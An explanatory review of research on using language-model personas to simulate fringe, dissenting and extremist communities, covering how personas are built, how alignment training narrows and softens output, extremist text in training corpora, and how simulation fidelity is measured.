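# How faithfully language models simulate dissenting and fringe communities

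## What it means to simulate a fringe community

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People can use one to imitate someone by describing that person to the model, asking a question, and taking the reply as a guess at what the person would have said. Researchers call the description a persona. In silicon sampling, also called synthetic sampling, they repeat this with hundreds of personas and count the replies as if they came from a survey.

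Simulating a community with a language model rests on an idea that *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) named algorithmic fidelity. On this account, a model contains many distributions of text rather than one average opinion, and the right prompt can draw out the one that belongs to a particular part of the population. This is easiest to believe for groups as large as Democrats and Republicans, and much less obvious for groups that are small or that most people distrust or find offensive.

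### How a model takes on a persona

When a model answers, nearly all it has to go on about its part is the text in front of it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, write this out for simulated societies, in which many copies of a model talk to one another. Before an agent speaks, the program joins four pieces of text into one prompt, $c$:

$$c = p + m + q + r$$

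Here $p$ is the persona, $m$ the agent's memory of earlier rounds, $q$ the question and $r$ what the other agents have just written to it; the plus signs mean that one text follows another. The model then draws its reply from a probability distribution $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The program doesn't store beliefs that a rule could look up or revise. So people who want a model to speak as someone else can change either the text or $\theta$, and most change the text.

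The simplest way to simulate a member of a fringe community is to give the model a label, such as "You are a vaccine sceptic from Ohio." Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts in 47 papers for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They found that researchers address the model directly ("You are…"), ask it to think of such a person, or stage an interview in which the persona has already answered a question about itself and the model continues. Researchers also convey the traits in different ways: in ordinary prose, as labelled categories on a form, or through a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five models, with personas that differed in race, ethnicity and gender. Interviews and names produced less stereotyped text and a closer match to real survey opinion. Interviews can also be used for fringe groups, for example by asking a persona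 whether it vaccinated its children, but names can't, because no surname indicates that a person refused.

A demographic profile contains even less. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the model received only a person's sex, age, education and income. In another, a model first expanded those four facts into a life story of 120 to 150 words, inventing a name, hobbies, a family and a most memorable experience. Neither version includes the person's convictions. Most middle-aged women in Ohio vaccinate their children, so a researcher who wants to simulate one who doesn't has to add that to the profile.

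Other personas are based on real records. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of how researchers build personas, describes some that consist of one respondent's answers to a survey, and *Synthia* (2025) generates personas from social media posts. A persona built from detailed data about one real person is called a digital twin.

Researchers disagree about whether more detailed personas make simulations more faithful. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that the more detailed and realistic the life story, the closer the spread of simulated personalities comes to the human one. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found nearly the reverse. Richer personas became harder to tell apart, lost the disagreements that exist inside human subgroups, and predicted behaviour worse than personas that gave only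 age and gender. The two studies measured different things, and a real person's life story adds information that an invented one cannot. But the loss of disagreement is the more worrying result for simulating a community whose members quarrel.

The remaining route is fine-tuning, which changes $\theta$ itself by training an existing model further on chosen text. *RedditPersona* (2026), for instance, is a framework for adapting a model to particular Reddit communities. The parameters then encode the community's habits of speech, so the prompt doesn't have to specify as much.

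### Base models and alignment training

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model only to continue text. At this stage it is called a base model, and if it is given the first half of an angry forum thread, it will probably continue it in the same angry tone. Alignment training then makes the model follow instructions, stay polite and decline harmful requests. Developers typically show it examples of good replies, then train it to produce the kinds of replies that raters prefer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that this training moves a model away from how people behave and towards how they ought to behave.

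Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to simulate a conspiracy theorist is asking a polite assistant to play one. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that this extra layer may narrow the range of output, because the same assistant character plays every other character. They also suggest that alignment training may simply make output less varied, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. Developers of the strongest models do not release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot compare them with the assistant versions.

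In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human answers, base models came closer to the human answers on questions where people disagreed widely. Instruction-tuned models, which have had at least part of the later training, did better where people agreed. A fringe community fits neither case well, because its members may agree almost completely with each other on a point that nearly everyone else rejects.

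### Dissenting, fringe and extremist groups

A dissenting community rejects a view that dominates its society or the larger group it belongs to. Catholics who want women priests and Republicans who want stricter gun laws are dissenters, though both groups may be large. A fringe community has defining beliefs that few people hold and that most consider outside respectable opinion. Examples include a tiny left-wing party that still plans for world revolution, a right-wing league that wants to restore the monarchy in a republic, a sect that has set a date for the end of the world, and, in most places, parents who refuse every vaccine.

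People with fringe views need not wish anyone harm, but extremists believe hostility is necessary. *The Social Construction of Extremism* (Berger, 2024) defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. The hostility can range from verbal attacks to discrimination to genocide, but the need for it must be unconditional. By this definition, a person who disapproves of a religion because of its tenets is not an extremist, but a person who demands the arrest or deportation of all its followers is. Parents who refuse vaccines would become extremists if they came to believe that their children could be safe only once doctors had been driven out. A left-wing cell is extremist if it believes that workers cannot be free as long as landlords are alive.

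Many scholars instead define extremism by its distance from the mainstream. Berger points out that, by this definition, the Nazi party would have stopped being extremist as it came to power, since it polled under 3 percent in 1924 and 39 percent in 1933. People who opposed slavery in the seventeenth century, he adds, would count as extremists even now. The choice of definition also affects how many documents a language model flags. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had language models sort the same 200,000 documents under Berger's definition, the British government's and that of the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid. One model, Gemma 4, flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the British government's.

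Governments also call their critics extremists. On June 4, 2026, Russia put OVD-Info, a group that gives legal help to detained protesters, on its list of extremists together with 35 other organisations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). Many of the 36 had ties to Memorial, which received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022 and which Russia's Supreme Court banned in April 2026. Taking part in an "extremist" organisation can bring up to 12 years in prison, Human Rights Watch adds. By the definitions used here, these groups are dissenters. The Batal Hajji brotherhood, a closed Sufi Muslim order from Ingushetia, is harder to classify. When the Supreme Court banned it in October, prosecutors linked its members to attacks on police and soldiers and alleged that affiliates had sold weapons to the gunmen at Moscow's Crocus City Hall, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Supreme Court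 Bans Ingush Sufi Muslim Order as 'Extremist'* (2026). Even if true, these allegations concern what some members did and don't establish what the order believes. Because the label covers such different groups, a model asked to speak as "a Russian extremist" might reasonably simulate either a legal-aid volunteer or a bomber.

Whether a belief is fringe also depends on place. The belief that God made humans in their present form within the last ten thousand years is common in the United States and rare in Scandinavia. Even specialists can need local knowledge to classify a document. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, closely read thirty of the flagged documents and could not classify four because they dealt with local politics outside the English-speaking and European world. If a persona doesn't specify a country and a date, the model has to supply them.

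Some simulations use the word "extremist" in a different sense. Chen and colleagues put five "extremists" among 104 agents and instructed them never to change their views and to give the highest or lowest rating on each scale, or, in a repeated game, always to betray the other player. Their experiments examine how a few unyielding agents affect a simulated crowd, but they involve no out-group and portray no actual movement.

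### Flattening, sanitizing and caricature

A hypothetical web forum has two hundred members, all parents who have refused vaccines for their children. One mother objects on religious grounds. One father might well accept the vaccines if the state did not pressure him to. A nurse turned against vaccines after her son had a seizure, a well-off couple think measles is mild, and one man is sure that the health ministry hides deaths. The nurse finds him embarrassing and tells him so. Members swear a lot, often about doctors.

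The variety in the invented forum also exists among real vaccine refusers. Solmaz, Ertek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons for Childhood Vaccine Refusal*, analysed 4,118 refusals from 2025 in the Turkish province of Batman, where parents gave 3.6 reasons each on average. Religious conviction figured in 26.1% of refusals by low-income parents and 12.9% of those by high-income parents. The view that vaccination is unnecessary was more common among high-income parents (34.5%) than low-income parents (24.3%). Holford, Fasce and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement*, found that people in their British samples who accepted one argument against vaccines tended to accept the others too. Their outlooks still fell into distinct profiles, including one hostile to science, one religious and traditional, and one devoted to free markets. So a faithful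 simulation might well show members agreeing with each other's arguments, but it should still show that they came to those views for different reasons.

Now suppose there are three simulations of this forum. In one, all two hundred members worry only about side effects. Each post would pass for genuine, and a reader would notice the fault only by reading the posts together. This is flattening, which means showing a group as more uniform than it is. Simulations can flatten extremist movements as much as parents' forums. *Siege*, a neo-Nazi tract, devotes more space to attacking white people and fellow neo-Nazis than to describing its racial enemies, according to an essay published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

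Another simulation keeps all the members' different reasons but leaves out their refusal. The father "has some questions" about mandates, the nurse suggests a chat with the paediatrician, and nobody swears. This is sanitizing, or showing a group as milder, politer or more conventional than it is. A health worker who rehearsed on this forum would be unprepared for the real one.

In the last case, the simulation keeps both the group's reasons and its anger but brings them into every topic. On a thread about school lunches, the mother quotes Revelation, the father calls the menu tyranny, and the man who distrusts the ministry says there is something in the milk. This is caricature, which exaggerates the traits that distinguish a group. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) counts a simulation as caricature when a reader can tell the persona's text from that of an unspecified person and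 the persona's typical traits crowd out the topic. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 wrote about identity and activism when asked to write about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person. Distinctiveness alone is not a fault, since parents who refuse vaccines should sound different when they discuss vaccines. The test is harder to apply to a forum with a cause, because its members do bring the cause into other threads, so a fair judge has to compare the simulation with their own posts.

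A simulation can easily fail in two of these ways at once. If all two hundred simulated members find something in the milk, the group looks stranger to outsiders than it is, and its members look more alike than they are. Grief-Albert and colleagues observed this combination in simulations of ordinary groups. They had three pairs of models, each a base model and its alignment-trained version, answer 59 survey questions about economics as Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. The trained versions made the differences between these groups about twice as large as in the human data, yet their answers shared 8 to 14 times as much wording with one another as the base models' answers did. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size. The study didn't simulate a fringe group, but shrinking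 such a group's differences in this way would sanitize it.

A model can also flatten and sanitize a community at the same time. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which found personas collapsing into one another in all eight models it examined, gives the example of two quite different personas who both answer "neutral" to a socially sensitive question. If either would really have objected, the model has made their answers identical and at least one of them milder.

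### Who wants such simulations

Survey researchers have a motive to simulate fringe communities because small groups are expensive to find. A random sample of 1,000 adults contains about ten members of a group that makes up one percent of the population. Cheaper polls that anyone can join do badly on small groups, as Courtney Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on polling and AI. She lists belief in conspiracy theories and support for political violence among the things these polls get wrong. Pew still refuses to replace respondents with a model because, it says, simulated answers stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, thinks simulators attract social scientists because they can change a simulated person's background at will and ask again. He doubts that the simulated people are accurate enough to be worth asking.

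Moderators of online platforms want to know how a community would react to a new rule, or which remarks its members would find offensive. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) criticize such substitution in general, but accept that it may be defensible where the work would expose real participants to distressing material, or where the simulation only supplements them. Political and health campaigns want to test messages on people who refuse to talk to them. For the Turkish parents, Solmaz and colleagues recommend building trust among those with low confidence, and reminding those who think the vaccine is pointless about the disease. A simulation that missed the differences among these parents would hide the need for two messages.

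Scholars of extremism have perhaps the strongest reason to simulate fringe communities, and the least margin for error. Their subjects may be dangerous to approach, unwilling to talk or in prison, and the scholars may want to see how a recruiter argues without helping one to recruit. They need the simulation to reproduce hostility accurately, but alignment training is designed to remove it.

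## What training gives a model to work with

A model can reproduce a community's hostility, jokes and quarrels only if something like them was in the text it learned from. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models because developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers study the few publicly available training datasets instead.

### Extremist text in an open corpus

Nikolaev and Mattheis drew their 200,000 documents at random from Dolma, an open corpus used to train the OLMo models. Dolma contains about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text. Much of it comes from public web crawls that other developers also use, so Nikolaev and Mattheis expect that most general-purpose models were trained on the same documents.

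Four open-weight models judged whether each document was extremist speech, using one definition at a time. Besides Berger's definition, they used the British government's and Schmid's. The British definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or help others do either. Schmid's lists traits such as fanaticism, intolerance and a readiness to let the ends justify the means. The models also judged every document with all three definitions in one prompt, which should flag at least as many documents as any single definition. Llama 3.3 flagged only 1,262 this way, compared with 1,356 under Berger's definition alone. GPT-4o mini then reread the documents that the four models had flagged. Of those that Gemma 4 flagged, it upheld 176 under Berger's definition (58 percent), 157 under Schmid's and 150 under the British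 one (77 percent each). Mattheis then read thirty of these upheld documents, ten for each definition.

Ten of the thirty texts contained extremist narratives. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six expressed hatred of a group, such as Muslims or Jews, but contained no extremist narrative. The rest included news reports, angry political talk and four texts that Mattheis could not classify. None of the thirty contained a jihadist narrative, and only one news story was about jihadists.

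Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their estimate as a lower bound because they could remove false positives but had no practical way to find extremist documents that the models had missed. By Mattheis's reading, about half of the documents that passed the filters were extremist or hateful. That is roughly 100 documents, or one in every 2,000 sampled. Dolma contains about five billion documents that are not computer code, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, hundreds of thousands of them are extremist or hateful.

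The absence of jihadist texts is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because a random sample of thirty flagged documents would miss them all about a fifth of the time even if one in twenty were jihadist. But there are other reasons to expect a shortage. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms remove the material of banned terrorist organisations, most of them jihadist, more strictly than other extremist material, and a corpus of English text leaves out whatever jihadists write in Arabic. So a model playing an American white nationalist can probably draw on what white nationalists wrote, while one playing a jihadist may have to rely more on news reports. Nobody has tested whether this makes the jihadist simulation worse. The study also does not count fringe groups that are not extremist, such as monarchists or parents who refuse vaccines.

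Even the best-covered extremists supply little text compared with the mainstream. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classed 2.17 percent of documents in a sample from a later version of Dolma as right-leaning, about forty times the extremist share. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets they examined, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3, with the widest gap in a dataset for alignment training. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it (r = 0.88). A correlation over eight issues, all from mainstream politics, can't prove that the data caused the models' stances, but it makes it plausible that a model's picture of a group depends on how much of the group's writing it was trained on.

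Some of the thirty texts were forum threads that had lost the breaks between posts, so several people's messages ran together. A model trained on such a thread learns the forum's vocabulary but little about who disagreed with whom.

### Reading the group's own language

Training on a group's posts doesn't guarantee that a model can understand them. Extremist forums develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow, and developers commonly filter out toxic text before training, which removes many examples of how those words are used. To measure the effect, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts for *IYKYK* from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Doctoral researchers who specialise in the rhetoric of these groups picked out 1,401 in-group words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

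Llama 3.3 then had to define a selection of these in-group words, and the experts graded its definitions. When the prompt contained only the word and an explanation of what in-group language is, 44.7 percent of the definitions for Incels were correct. With fuller instructions that named the forum, plus ten posts that used the word, 90.3 percent were correct, compared with 73.5 percent for Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues attribute this difference to Stormfront's frequent use of acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't infer from context. Many Incels words, by contrast, recombine a few familiar parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx".

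In two of the published errors, Llama made a post milder than it was. On Incels, "roping" means suicide and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama paraphrased a post using these terms as saying that ordinary people form romantic relationships while isolated ones suffer distress or rage. On Stormfront, a poster signed off with KLASP, which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and Llama expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". Two examples can't establish a tendency, but they show that a model can sanitize a community by misreading its language, even when it isn't avoiding offensive content. Outright refusals to define a word were rare and came mostly when the prompt gave no research purpose.

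A persona prompt usually names the group but includes none of its posts, so it gives the model more help than the least detailed prompt in this experiment and much less than the most detailed. The study tested reading. Writing as a member is probably harder, because a model may define a word correctly and still use it where no member would. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

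### Text by outsiders

Much of the available writing about a fringe group comes from outsiders, such as reporters, researchers, worried relatives and opponents. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters because web text rarely identifies its author. An outsider may well have written a page that mentions a group by name, so a prompt that names the group could lead a model to imitate outsiders' descriptions.

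Wang and colleagues tested whether models' personas of sixteen demographic identities resemble members of those groups or outsiders imitating them. Of their 3,200 human participants, some answered questions as members of a group and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then compared both sets of answers with those of four models, using six measures of similarity. When asked what it is like to be such a person in American society, personas with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and non-binary personas in 16. One of the four models was "uncensored," so a habit of refusing can't be the whole explanation.

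The White personas resembled outsiders' imitations even more often, in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to White Americans seldom mentioning that they are White, while other people do mention it when describing them. Something similar may happen with fringe groups. On a forum where everyone has refused vaccines, nobody needs to introduce herself as a vaccine refuser, but a newspaper has to use some such label. A model prompted with the label would then draw on newspaper coverage rather than the forum. This is an inference from demographic groups, and the same experiment with members of a fringe community would test it.

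Some text is hard to classify as insiders' or outsiders'. Two documents in the Dolma sample came from a site where investigators publish leaked chat logs from extremist communities. Members wrote the messages, but the investigators chose which ones to publish.

### How alignment training narrows and softens

Alignment training works on whatever the base model has learned. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out what happens when the people who rate replies disagree. In the usual procedure, raters see two replies and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from the version they started with. Take two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and let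 a share $p$ of raters prefer $y$. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of getting $y$ are

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose the starting model, asked how a father feels about a vaccine mandate, writes a furious reply and a measured one equally often, and 80 percent of raters prefer the measured one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises the raters' four-to-one odds to the tenth power, which makes the measured reply about a million times as likely as the furious one. Even a 55 to 45 split among raters becomes about 88 to 12 in the model's replies. The answers become less varied because one reply is now much more likely than the other, and milder because the raters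 happened to prefer the measured one.

The formula describes an end point that real training may not reach. Slocum and colleagues also note that some disagreement among raters is noise, in which case magnifying the majority helps. The effect on personas also depends on what raters were shown. If developers had shown them a request to play the furious father, and they had preferred the reply that stayed in character, the same formula would have favoured the furious reply. Outsiders can't see how often companies train on such requests. So there is a proof of the narrowing, but the claim that raters' tastes soften fringe personas is still a conjecture.

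Some findings make the conjecture more plausible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier research finding that raters favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. People who judge one reply at a time also can't notice that all the replies are alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), stories by alignment-trained models beat the base model's stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons, but the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Alignment training might likewise make each post in a simulated forum read better while making the forum as a whole less varied.

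Studies disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of a model's output. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found in two OLMo models that training on raters' preferences reduced variety much more than training on example replies did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found large losses at the example stage, which preference training sometimes partly reversed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are too varied to begin with, and that training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

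Researchers also disagree about whether base models flatten differences in opinion. Wang and colleagues argue that the basic training objective erases differences within groups because it rewards a model for the likelier text. *SimBench* argues the opposite, that a base model is penalised whenever it gives too little probability to something people did write, which pushes it to keep rare opinions at their true frequency. The mathematics supports *SimBench*, since the model that matches the real frequencies exactly gets the best possible score. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested had all been through later training, so their experiment can't show that the basic objective was at fault. Real base models still don't match the real frequencies exactly, as the shrunken group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured show.

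### Losing the other side

Training can weaken a model's ability to take on a viewpoint when instructed, although people who simulate a community often assume that a clear instruction will override the model's default manner. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side of everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. Throughout the training, they asked each model to answer from the opposite side. The models did so easily at first, but increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

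Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could no longer find the opposing answer or would not give it. They showed each model the two answers and asked which one expressed the opposing view. Models that failed to take the other side mostly failed to recognise it too, and refusal explained only a small share of cases. A little extra training on recognition raised Llama's scores for both recognising and taking the other side from near zero to over 90 percent, and left its default preference largely unchanged. The researchers caution that the two tasks used similar wording, so some of the recovery may be practice on one carrying over to the other.

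When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers, the loss came later, and some could still argue for a position they no longer selected. A simulated dissenter might therefore write a convincing post and still choose the mainstream answer in a survey. The experiment is the most direct evidence that one-sided training damages a model's ability to speak for the other side. However, it covered reasonable disagreements, and its training was far more one-sided than a commercial developer's. It also included nothing offensive, so it doesn't show how much refusal contributes when a model is asked to simulate a neo-Nazi.

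### Agreement and disagreement in SimBench

*SimBench* compares model predictions with human answers from 20 datasets, including opinion polls, personality tests and moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means the predicted spread of answers matches the human one exactly, and 0 means the prediction was no better than an even split among the options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80.

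To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, the study compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means the answers split evenly. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

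*SimBench* also separates the effects of tuning. Narrower answers lowered scores by 1.74 points, but other changes, probably including a better grasp of instructions, raised them by 6.46, leaving tuned models 4.72 points ahead of base models. However, *SimBench* tested the two kinds of model differently. It took a base model's answer from the probabilities the model gave each option, but asked a tuned model to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each one. Tuned models did far worse when they were also scored on their probabilities, often worse than an even split across the options. Silicon sampling, in which each persona simply answers, may be closer to reading probabilities than to asking for estimates.

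Scores fell most when the prompt specified a group by its convictions. On questions chosen because groups differed strongly, specifying religiosity lowered the score by 9.91 points compared with simulating the whole population, while specifying political ideology lowered it by 4.97 and gender by only 1.24. This suggests that groups defined by belief are harder to simulate than demographic groups, but the study included only groups with at least 300 respondents, which in an ordinary survey excludes almost every fringe community.

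The evidence on unpopular beliefs is mixed. *SimBench* describes performance on conspiracy beliefs as extremely poor and connects it with other studies in which aligned models play villains badly. But the five best models scored between 16 and 33 on its conspiracy questions, clearly above the zero they would get for predicting an even split. The same models scored below zero on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. On a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 and the other four between 25 and 29. In all these tests the models predicted the answers of a broad sample, most of whom were not conspiracy theorists or authoritarians, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would play one.

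### Labels and slogans

Narrowing and softening would make a fringe persona bland, but they don't explain why some personas turn into caricatures. One explanation is that a group's name appears mostly in text about what the group is known for. A page that contains the word "flat-earther" is usually about the shape of the earth, while a flat-earther's opinions on rent or football appear elsewhere, without the label. When a prompt says "You are a flat-earther", the most likely continuation may therefore be the group's best-known claim, whatever the question was. GPT-4 did roughly this in a study by Wang and colleagues. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

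This account is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to what members of the group had written, though not all the way. Lutz and colleagues also found less stereotyping with names. These results suggest that the labels themselves affect the answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that only the alignment-trained versions of models exaggerated the groups they simulated. This is evidence against the idea that the link between label and slogan comes straight from the training text, because base models are closest to that text and should then exaggerate the most. Alignment training may make a model follow an instruction such as "answer as a Democrat" so thoroughly that every answer displays the assigned trait. Or survey questions may leave no room for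 slogans, and base models would exaggerate in free text. Researchers could test these explanations by having both versions of a model write as the same flat-earther about rent and football, and counting how often the shape of the earth comes up.

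## How fidelity is measured

Researchers compare simulated and real communities on individual answers, the overall spread of answers, the differences between subgroups, or writing style, and some ask people or other models to judge the result. A simulation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. The choice of measure matters a great deal for small groups, because a simulation that leaves the group out can get the best possible score on one common measure.

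### Individual answers and their spread

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 60 choose the first of three answers to a question, 25 the second and 15 the third. Simulation X reproduces this split exactly but assigns the answers to members at random. Simulation Y gives everyone the majority answer. Simulation Z gives 95 randomly chosen members the first answer and the other five the second.

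Individual accuracy is the share of members whose simulated answer matches their real one. Under X, a member who chose the first answer has a 60 percent chance of being assigned it, and the chances for the other two answers are 25 and 15 percent. The expected match is therefore

$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.445$$

or 44.5 percent. Y is right about all 60 members of the majority and nobody else. Z matches $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.5825$, or about 58 percent. By this measure X is the worst of the three, although it is the only one that keeps both minorities at their real size.

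Total variation distance compares the two splits and ignores who gave which answer. If $P_k$ is the real share choosing answer $k$ and $Q_k$ the simulated share, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

This equals the share of simulated members whose answers would have to change for the simulated split to match the real one. For Y it is ½ × (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40, and for Z it is ½ × (0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.35.

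| Simulation | Split | Expected individual match | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60/25/15, at random | 44.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 100/0/0 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Z | 95/5/0, at random | about 58% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Scoring a model on individual accuracy rewards flattening the differences within a community. When a model has no information that separates one member from another, it matches the most individuals by giving everyone the most common answer. This conflict between individual accuracy and matching the spread of answers shrinks as the model learns more about each person, and a model that knew every member's answer would be perfect on both measures. Digital twins fall between these two cases. *Twin-2K-500*, a set of twins based on real respondents, reached an individual accuracy of 0.717, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2026). That is 87.7 percent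 of the human ceiling, which reflects how consistently people repeat their own answers, but the twins' answers varied markedly less than people's. *Mind the Gaps* also reports that training a model to match the spread of answers can lower its accuracy on single responses.

A recorded answer is also an unreliable standard for an individual, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) treats each answer as one draw from a person's own distribution. Say a woman would give the three answers above with probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent, and on the day of the survey she happens to give the second. The paper's version of accuracy counts a model as right if its most likely answer is the recorded one. A model with exactly her probabilities is therefore wrong, while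 a model that always gives the second answer is right, although its total variation distance from her distribution is 0.75. If she had given the first answer, the model with her probabilities and a model that always gives the first answer would both have been right. Even over many questions, this kind of accuracy can't distinguish a perfect simulation from one that always gives the most likely answer.

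To get around this, Wang, Chen and Wen had 193 people answer 100 subjective questions by dividing a set of "probability balls" among the options. This gives a full distribution for each person on each question, but it relies on people knowing their own inclinations.

A simulation can still score well on measures of spread after losing a very small group. If two members in 100 hold a view and the simulation gives everyone the opposite one, it provides no information about those two people. Yet the overall percentage is off by only two points, which is within the sampling error of an ordinary poll, and the total variation distance is 0.02. Individual accuracy is 98 percent, which is higher than the 96.1 percent expected from a simulation that keeps two dissenters but picks them at random.

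Jensen-Shannon distance is more sensitive to such losses. It compares each split with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical splits to 1 for splits with no answer in common. Its logarithms measure relative change, so a loss of two points counts for more when an answer had only two points to begin with. When a view held by 2 percent of people disappears, the distance is 0.10, while a shift from 50/50 to 52/48 gives 0.017. Total variation distance is 0.02 in both cases. Researchers often report the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which makes small distances look even smaller.

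### Subgroups and connections between answers

Simulation X reproduces the overall spread of answers perfectly but would mislead anyone who wanted to know who holds which view. If the 15 people who gave the third answer all belonged to a chapel with 20 members, X would give that answer to only about three chapel members and to about 12 people elsewhere in the community. Researchers have to compare real and simulated answers within each subgroup to detect this error.

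Comparing subgroup averages is a weak test of fidelity, because a group that is half furious and half delighted has the same average as one that is uniformly indifferent. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares a model's judgements with the full distribution of judgements in each demographic group. It does this with and without naming the group in the prompt, because naming it can move the model's judgements either closer to the group's real ones or further away. Running both prompts would be useful for fringe personas, where researchers could easily assume that naming the group helps.

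Grief-Albert and colleagues used another common measure, the gap between groups. It shows whether a simulation exaggerates or shrinks a difference, but it misses errors that shift both groups by the same amount in the same direction.

A simulation can get subgroup totals right and still get the relationships between beliefs wrong. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), a study of simulated reasoning and personality, checks whether correlations between traits match those in people, separately from whether each trait has the right distribution. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) includes a similar test because people's behaviour often depends on combinations of traits. Among the Turkish parents described earlier, for example, religious objections to vaccines were more common in low-income families. A simulation could have the right numbers of religious objectors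 and low-income families but miss this link.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* also looks at how simulated people get things wrong. It uses reasoning questions with a tempting but incorrect answer and counts how often simulated people give that answer rather than make some other mistake. The same idea can be applied to a conspiracy forum without a reasoning test. A yes-or-no question would count a simulated member as correct even if they rejected the official account for reasons that no believer gives.

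### Style and tone

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a simulated member is too polite. For free text, *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic meetings, uses three measures. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the real speaker's remarks that were kept out of its training. The classifier fool rate is the share of simulated remarks that a separate program, trained to tell one speaker's remarks from everyone else's, accepts as that speaker's. Speaker attribution accuracy tests whether the remarks are also distinctive, since a remark such as "I agree with the last speaker" might pass for anybody's and so do well on the fool rate alone. The study also scores whether the resemblance lasts as the meeting goes on.

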